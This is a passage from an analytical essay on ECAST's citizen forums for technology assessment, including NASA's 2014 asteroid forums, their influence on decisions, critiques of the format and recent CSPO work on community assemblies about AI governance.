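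The observers' notes are weaker evidence. Participants at past forums often referred to the briefing materials, which ECAST takes as a sign that people had absorbed them. But participants would also refer to the materials if these had steered the discussion. Observers also cannot record the effect of facts the organisers left out. ECAST could test for steering directly by giving randomly chosen tables different versions of the briefing. One forum has only about 14 tables, which at best is enough to detect a large effect, but forums in four cities would have more than 50.

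In *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment*, Durán and Pirtle (2020) ask how much participants should know. They argue that participants should learn how a scientific question came to seem important and then decide for themselves, without a test of technical knowledge, whether they are ready to discuss it. They examined ECAST's 2014 forums for NASA and thought that participants should have heard more about why exploring Mars had come to matter. This is a useful correction, because people who don't know how a goal arose may accept it without question. But whoever writes a history of Mars exploration has to choose which facts to include, and an enthusiast would choose differently from a sceptic.

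### Objections to the format

In *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*, Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) criticise most organisers for treating the public as something that already exists and only needs sampling, and participation as a ready-made procedure for a single event. They argue that organisers partly create the public by choosing whom to invite and what to ask. ECAST, for example, excludes advocates, which produces what Kaplan and colleagues themselves call a "disinterested public", one that would not otherwise have gathered.

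Chilvers and Kearnes propose four changes:

- Organisers should examine how their own framing and exclusions affect the result.
- They should consider an event alongside other kinds of participation, such as protest, online activity and everyday use of a technology.
- They should think ahead about the harm that new democratic methods might do.
- They should treat participation as part of how science and democracy already work, and not as an addition to them.

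Kaplan and colleagues reply that ECAST has followed many of these paths. It has revised its method from one project to the next, adding written reasons, focus groups and the option of refusal. But the central event is still a day of set questions at small tables, and it has to be fairly uniform if organisers want to compare cities, so the criticism of one-off events still applies. Chilvers and Kearnes underrate an advantage of fixed formats, however. If an organiser announces the rules in advance, outsiders can see when a sponsor has departed from them.

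Sclove also answered more practical objections, some of them from members of Congress. Some members thought that participation would usurp their authority. He replied, convincingly, that the results are only advice, and that members who talk to lobbyists every day can safely listen to ordinary people. Others remembered the town hall meetings on health care that angry crowds had disrupted in August 2009. Sclove replied that organised groups could not hijack a consensus conference because its participants are "randomly chosen". This contradicts his own description of the Danish method, in which people volunteer and the organisers then select among them. A campaign could tell its supporters to apply to an ECAST forum too. Screening works only if applicants are honest, so facilitators and small tables are better protection against shouting.

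One objection is that participation is redundant because Congress already holds hearings. Sclove replied that witnesses at hearings are mostly experts and representatives of organised groups. Legislators also cannot easily know what their constituents would think about a technology that does not exist yet. This is the strongest of his replies. It shows that the information would be new to Congress, but not that members would want it.

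He estimated that a consensus conference with 24 participants in the United States would cost $400,000 to $800,000, compared with $700,000 to $1.4 million in 2009 dollars for an OTA study. But a forum relies on existing expert analysis for its briefing, so it is an extra expense and not a cheaper substitute. He also expected participatory projects to take two to 12 months, much less than an OTA report, but ECAST's projects usually take 18 months to three years.

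In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* article based on his report, Sclove cites a suggestion in *Nature* that participatory assessment might have helped the government avoid spending $9 billion on a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. This is a poor example, because the government hardly needed a forum to learn that local people had opposed the project for years. Sclove also warned that forums with no chance of influencing a decision could waste money and leave participants frustrated or angry.

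## What the forums found and whether they changed decisions

By 2021, ECAST had counted 40 forums with about 2,100 participants across 18 American cities, according to Kaplan and colleagues. Not all were day-long events. Eleven took place online, and three were meetings of a few dozen people at most. The other 26 were part of six larger projects and had 1,746 of the participants.

| Years | Subject | Main sponsor | Sites | Participants | Average per site |
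|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Biodiversity | UN biodiversity convention | 4 | 277 | 69 |
| 2014 | Asteroids | NASA | 2 | 186 | 93 |
| 2015 | Climate and energy | UN climate convention | 4 | 275 | 69 |
| 2015–18 | Climate resilience | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 8 | 489 | 61 |
| 2017–19 | Climate intervention research | Sloan Foundation | 4 | 202 | 51 |
| 2018–19 | Driverless vehicles | Charles Koch and Sloan foundations | 4 | 317 | 79 |

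Only the NASA project averaged the 80 to 100 people that ECAST aims for, though the driverless vehicle forums came very close. The climate intervention average may understate forum attendance, because Kaplan and colleagues list four locations but describe forums in only two cities. If the other two locations held focus groups of 15 to 20 people each, the two forums averaged between 81 and 86 people.

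Low attendance matters less at a forum than in a poll, but it leaves very few people from the hardest-to-recruit groups. Even at the well-attended NASA forums, only about four participants lacked a high school diploma, and about one in nine called themselves conservative, compared with four in ten Americans.

### The NASA asteroid forums

In 2013 NASA was planning to move an asteroid, or a piece of one, into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study. The agency asked outsiders for ideas about its asteroid programme, and ECAST proposed citizen forums. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) is the organisers' full account. Ninety-eight people met in Phoenix on 8 November 2014 and 88 in Boston a week later. An online forum brought the total to more than 250 (CSPO, *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*) but produced too little material for ECAST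 to analyse.

NASA was considering two ways to retrieve asteroid material. Under option A, a spacecraft would enclose a whole asteroid, about ten metres across, in an inflatable bag. Under option B, it would land on a much larger asteroid and pick up a boulder one to three metres across with robotic arms. NASA's early estimates put each option below $1.25 billion, and both would test the same solar-powered engine. Option A was expected to provide more material, but nobody could be sure of the asteroid's size or composition before capturing it. Option B would let scientists choose their boulder, but it might not come loose.

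Participants preferred the boulder by 76 per cent to 24. They said it gave NASA more control over what it brought back, relied on proven technology and would do more to help protect the Earth from asteroids. Supporters of the bag thought it less risky and liked its other possible uses, such as clearing debris from orbit. Kaplan and colleagues later called the preference for the boulder "nearly unanimous", which is true only of Boston, where 90.7 per cent of individuals and all 12 tables chose it. In Phoenix, 62.4 per cent of individuals and nine of the 15 tables did.

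It is hard to say why the cities differed so much. In Boston, 77 per cent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42 per cent in Phoenix. The European Space Agency also landed a probe on a comet between the two forums, so the Boston participants had just seen a week of news about landing on small bodies in space.

The briefing probably helped option B in both cities, because it described the boulder as more useful for planetary defence. A spacecraft carrying the boulder would be heavier, so its gravity could pull a dangerous asteroid off course more effectively. This point was technically sound, but participants who gave it as a reason were repeating what the organisers had told them.

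The ballot also asked which option was better "given NASA's Proving Ground strategy", the agency's plan to test equipment and skills in stages before going to Mars. Tomblin and colleagues examined the effect of this wording and concluded that it had not unduly swayed people. A more serious limitation is that the ballot had no box for rejecting both options. Two Phoenix tables failed to agree on either option because they thought private companies should do the exploring.

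### Bombs, telescopes and Mars

The forums also covered asteroid detection, defence against an impact and the exploration of Mars. Eighty-eight per cent of participants wanted to detect asteroids with telescopes in space, rather than with the existing system or a larger network on the ground.

For defence, participants considered ten scenarios in which an asteroid might hit the Earth. The most popular response across all of them was a nuclear explosion, closely followed by crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid. Many people accepted the bomb only when the asteroid could devastate a continent or the whole planet, and a few refused it even then. The briefing materials mentioned the cost of crashing a spacecraft but gave no cost for the nuclear option. Tomblin and colleagues think this may have led participants to assume the bomb was cheaper.

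Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs the website NASA Watch, asked in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made* (2015) what value there was in having "lightly-briefed novices" choose between a bomb and a collision. His criticism is fair on the engineering, since a vote cannot show which method would work. But participants also had to say who should be in charge, and their views on that are worth having. When they discussed detection, they favoured a partnership led by the United States. After considering nuclear weapons, they moved towards an international consortium that included NASA. In the first scenario, participants raised governance in 27 written answers, 26 of which concerned the nuclear option.

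The Mars vote shows how much a result can depend on the choices offered. Sending astronauts to orbit the planet while robots explored the surface came first, with 48 per cent. A permanent settlement got 35 per cent and a short landing 17 per cent. The most popular plan would not have landed astronauts, although 52 per cent voted for one of the two plans that would. At one table a participant interrupted the discussion of mission types to say, "I don't recall hearing a purpose for this." The organisers concluded that a future forum might do better to discuss why people should go to Mars before asking how.

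### What NASA did with the votes

ECAST sent NASA an interim report on the two capture options on 1 December 2014, and a supplement nine days later. In late March 2015 NASA chose the boulder option. The results arrived in time only because the organisers had cut their preparation from six months to five. Tomblin and colleagues think the extra month would have cleared up some of the participants' confusion.

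So most participants agreed with NASA's eventual decision. There is also reasonable evidence that officials considered their views. Kaplan and colleagues write that the feedback was part of the decision process, alongside many technical factors. NASA stated, in SpaceRef's *Innovative Study Supports Asteroid Initiative, Journey To Mars*, that its decision makers had "evaluated the perspectives" of the participants. But NASA released this statement five months after its choice and didn't say when the evaluation took place.

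None of this shows that the forums changed the outcome. To show that, one would need to know which option NASA's managers favoured in November 2014 and whether any of them switched after reading the interim report. Tomblin and colleagues left the question to future research. The Brookings commentary *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative*, whose author has also written with ECAST co-founder David Guston, praises the project but concedes that NASA could have picked the boulder on technical merits alone. It argues that the benefit was that NASA could now call the decision responsive to public values, but NASA would have gained this whether or not anyone changed their mind. If participants had voted for the bag, the forums would have been a much better test of NASA's willingness to listen.

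Cowing at first thought the forums had come after the decision. He then added an update saying he had been told that early results reached NASA beforehand, which fits the December dates. The correction does not affect his broader complaint that NASA had decided to fly the mission without asking the public, that many planetary scientists doubted its value, and that Congress was on record against it. Cowing asked whether participants had seen any of this criticism. Kaplan and colleagues themselves later concluded that the project's framing was too narrow because of NASA's priorities.

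The forums may have had more influence on planetary defence, which was not their main subject. Kaplan and colleagues report that, at a public event in March 2018, a NASA official said the participants' emphasis on planetary defence had influenced the agency's creation of an office for it. This is better evidence of influence than the boulder decision offers, because an insider named a specific effect. The forums may have strengthened the case for the office, but NASA had other good reasons to create it. Its spending on finding and tracking nearby asteroids had already risen from about $6 million in 2010 to $40 million in 2014, and in September 2014 its inspector general had criticised the programme's loose management.

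The mission to collect a boulder from an asteroid never launched. The Trump administration proposed cancelling it in 2017, and NASA closed it down but kept developing the solar-powered engine. Nobody had asked the participants about the most important decision, whether to fly the mission at all.

### Three projects further from Washington

ECAST's next federal project had a different purpose, which was to educate people and build up science museums. The education office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) paid for forums on how communities should prepare for hazards such as extreme heat and drought. ECAST designed the forums with local planners, tested them in two science museums and then trained six more museums to run them. The museums learned quickly. Some planners used the results, but many did not. NOAA still gave the Museum of Science in Boston another grant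 in 2018 to repeat the forums in 20 more cities, since they could meet the agency's goals without affecting any local plan.

ECAST deliberately kept its climate intervention project at a distance from decisions. The organisers had declined to hold a forum on Harvard's sunlight-reflection experiment, and they aimed the results of this broader project at scientists, research funders and people designing rules for the field. Kaplan and colleagues believe this distance made the project more rigorous and legitimate, but they admit it also prevented them from tracing any effect on a decision the way they could with NASA. When a project is independent in this way, there may be no particular official waiting to hear from the participants.

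The driverless vehicle project had many more partners, including the carmaker Audi, the Federal Highway Administration and the American Public Transportation Association. Missions Publiques, a French non-profit, was planning discussions across Europe, Asia and the United States, and ECAST ran the American ones. Boston, Washington and Phoenix held theirs in May 2019. Buffalo followed in August, after ECAST offered its materials to any city willing to pay for its own event. The organisers had expected transport planners to be the main users, but found that companies were more interested.

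Buffalo was the exception, because its regional transportation council used the results of the session on local issues to guide its strategic plan for automated vehicles. Most of these projects cannot be linked to a specific public plan in this way. But Kaplan and colleagues do not identify a provision that the council would have written differently without the forum. The council had also invested its own resources in the event, so it was probably readier than most to use the results.

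Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forums are most useful when they feed into a particular decision and have a champion inside the organisation making it. These cases fit that conclusion, but there are only a handful, and the organisers chose and described them. As of 2021 the organisers had not formally measured the forums' outcomes, though they were working with another researcher on a National Science Foundation-funded study of how forums affect experts. Even Durán and Pirtle's critique of the Mars briefing did not come wholly from outside, since Pirtle was among the NASA staff whom Tomblin and colleagues thanked for their help.

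A better test would not be very expensive. Before a forum, officials could privately record which option they preferred and how sure they were, then do so again after reading the results. Someone independent could check a year or two later what they had done. Including similar officials who never saw the results would help, because people change their minds for other reasons too. To learn how the forum affects participants, ECAST could give a comparison group the briefing without the discussion. Tomblin and colleagues similarly recommended trying out the briefing on control groups.

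### Dependence on sponsors

In 2016, the Department of Energy commissioned forums on nuclear waste disposal. ECAST had fully designed them and scheduled them in five places, but the change of presidential administration led to the project's cancellation before participants could give their views.

ECAST then turned to foundations, local governments and coalitions that included companies. It still received some federal money from NOAA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, for projects that began in 2018 or 2019. Foundations are less exposed to elections than federal departments, but they don't make public decisions such as licensing reactors or planning roads.

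CSPO returned to nuclear issues in 2023 with a project across Arizona on siting nuclear waste with the consent of the communities that would host it. It has also been working with Canadian and American partners, with Sloan Foundation funding, on public views of removing carbon dioxide from the air. An earlier project on human gene editing held online discussions with 43 people and planned three large forums. CSPO dates that project from 2019 to 2022 and intended its results to feed into a global citizens' assembly.

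In Vinton, Louisiana, CSPO is consulting people who live near Project Cypress, a planned facility for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. CSPO says it wants to learn how residents would like the developers to engage with them. This could be useful to the residents, but it is a narrower question than whether they want the facility. ECAST's climate intervention forums, by contrast, had explicitly let people say no.

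CSPO lists the Arizona, carbon removal and Louisiana projects as continuing. The list includes their aims but not their findings, or how much federal funding survived the change of administration in 2025. CSPO scheduled three more forums for 3 October 2026, in Massachusetts, West Virginia and Arizona, to ask the public a question Sarewitz has long asked, who should decide what publicly funded science is for.

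### Community assemblies on artificial intelligence

CSPO has also begun to help with public discussion of artificial intelligence. On 18 September 2026 it hosted a two-hour workshop. CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced it as a chance to shape a toolkit for "community assemblies", which the organisers planned to write in October. The workshop was therefore a planning session for people who might run such assemblies, not a citizen forum, and there are no votes to report. One of the three speakers was Mahmud Farooque, who has helped run ECAST's forums since the NASA project.

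The toolkit is part of the Citizens' Track on AI governance, a campaign to connect local discussions with the international bodies considering rules for AI. CSPO helps with the campaign but does not lead it. Connected by Data's *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (2026) lists the twelve organisations and networks that arranged the campaign's meeting at the United Nations in Geneva in July, and CSPO is not among them.

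In *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (2026), Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public say over data, distinguishes three kinds of event. A community conversation lasts up to three hours and is open to whoever turns up. A citizens' assembly is much longer and more formal. A community assembly falls between the two. Local groups organise it, choose from a set of learning and discussion activities, and agree on messages they want others to act on. Community assemblies should be cheaper than an ECAST forum and could reach many more places. But if each group picks its own activities, it will be harder to compare the results or check what participants heard.

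The workshop also drew on the Public AI Voice and Engagement Case Book, which is not CSPO's work either. The University of Sheffield funded it and ran it with Connected by Data and other partners. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that the case book covers more than 80 projects from the previous five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. That total may include many people who only answered a survey, because Davies's call for entries in *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026) invited research on public attitudes as well as citizens' assemblies. A single large survey can have more respondents than ECAST had participants in a decade. Davies also asked people who had commissioned or run projects to submit them, so the case book probably shares the main weakness of ECAST's record, its reliance on organisers'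 own accounts.

The campaign has a plan for getting results to people with power. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Davies and three colleagues, proposes "docking points" in the official process, where leaders would "hear, consider and engage with" the public's conclusions. That would improve on the resilience forums, whose results many planners ignored. Governments would still have to do only about as much with the results as NASA says it did with the asteroid votes.
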